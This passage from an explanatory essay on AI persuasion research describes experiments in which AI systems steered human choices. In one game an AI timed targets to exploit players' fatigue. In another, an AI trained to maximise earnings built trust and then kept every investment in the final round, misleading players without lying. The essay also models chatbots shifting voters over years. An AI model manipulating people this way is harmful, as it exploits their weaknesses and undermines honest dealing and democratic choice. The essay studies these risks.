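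The players reasonably chose the square that seemed more rewarding, but the AI controlled what they saw. Hiding the news about Baker's bribes is the same kind of interference.

The researchers tried the method on two other games. In one, players had to press a key when they saw an orange circle but not when they saw a blue triangle. The AI chose when the rare triangles would appear and put more of them near the end, when people made more mistakes. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the triangles appeared at random. The AI exploited a weakness but caused only about two extra mistakes in 350 attempts.

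In the other game, players could invest money with the AI. The researchers tripled each investment, and the AI chose how much to give back. An AI trained to earn as much as possible was generous at first, then gave back less, and kept everything in the last round. It never lied, but it gave players a false idea of how it would treat them. Another AI, trained with the same method to make both sides' earnings equal, produced a smaller earnings gap than a partner who repaid random amounts.

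These games differed from everyday life because the AI controlled every reward, the stakes were a few cents, and players had no one else to ask. A voter can talk to her sister, read a newspaper or hear from Adams's campaign. CSIRO's *AI's influence on human decision making* (2021), a statement from the Australian agency where Dezfouli worked, quotes him calling the research "theoretical". But some apps are more like these games than an election is. A company that runs a mobile game controls nearly every reward in it and can watch how each player responds.

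### Years with one chatbot

No experiment has followed people through years of persuasion, and the existing results can't show what would happen. Suppose one conversation moves the voter 10 points towards Baker, and 40% of the effect is left a month later, roughly as in the 2025 project. If she has a conversation like this every month, and each effect keeps fading at the same rate, the total just after a conversation approaches:

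10 + 4 + 1.6 + 0.64 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

That effect would be substantial but would stop growing. However, if effects faded at that rate, almost nothing of a single conversation's effect would be left after ten months, and the 2026 follow-up found about a seventh of the AI's effect still there. If that seventh were permanent, monthly conversations would move her across the whole 100-point scale in about six years, which is hard to believe because she would have heard most of the arguments before. The true figure could lie almost anywhere between these extremes.

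No one has tested what happens when people rely on a single provider for nearly everything they know about politics. Participants in these experiments still had their usual news and friends. Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for both sides. In a real campaign, rival chatbots might partly cancel each other out, but a company with most of the market could push everyone the same way. Moving 10 voters in every 1,000 would mean 10,000 votes among a million people, which could decide a close election.

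Far stronger models are untested too. The experiments with debaters and canvassers ended in May 2026, and companies have released stronger models since. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with a hundred times as much computing power would add only about 3 points to its persuasive effect. If chatbots persuade mainly by making many claims, a cleverer one may gain little, because people can read only so fast. But a much cleverer AI might find arguments or human weaknesses that no human persuader has thought of, and an estimate based on today's methods wouldn't account for them.
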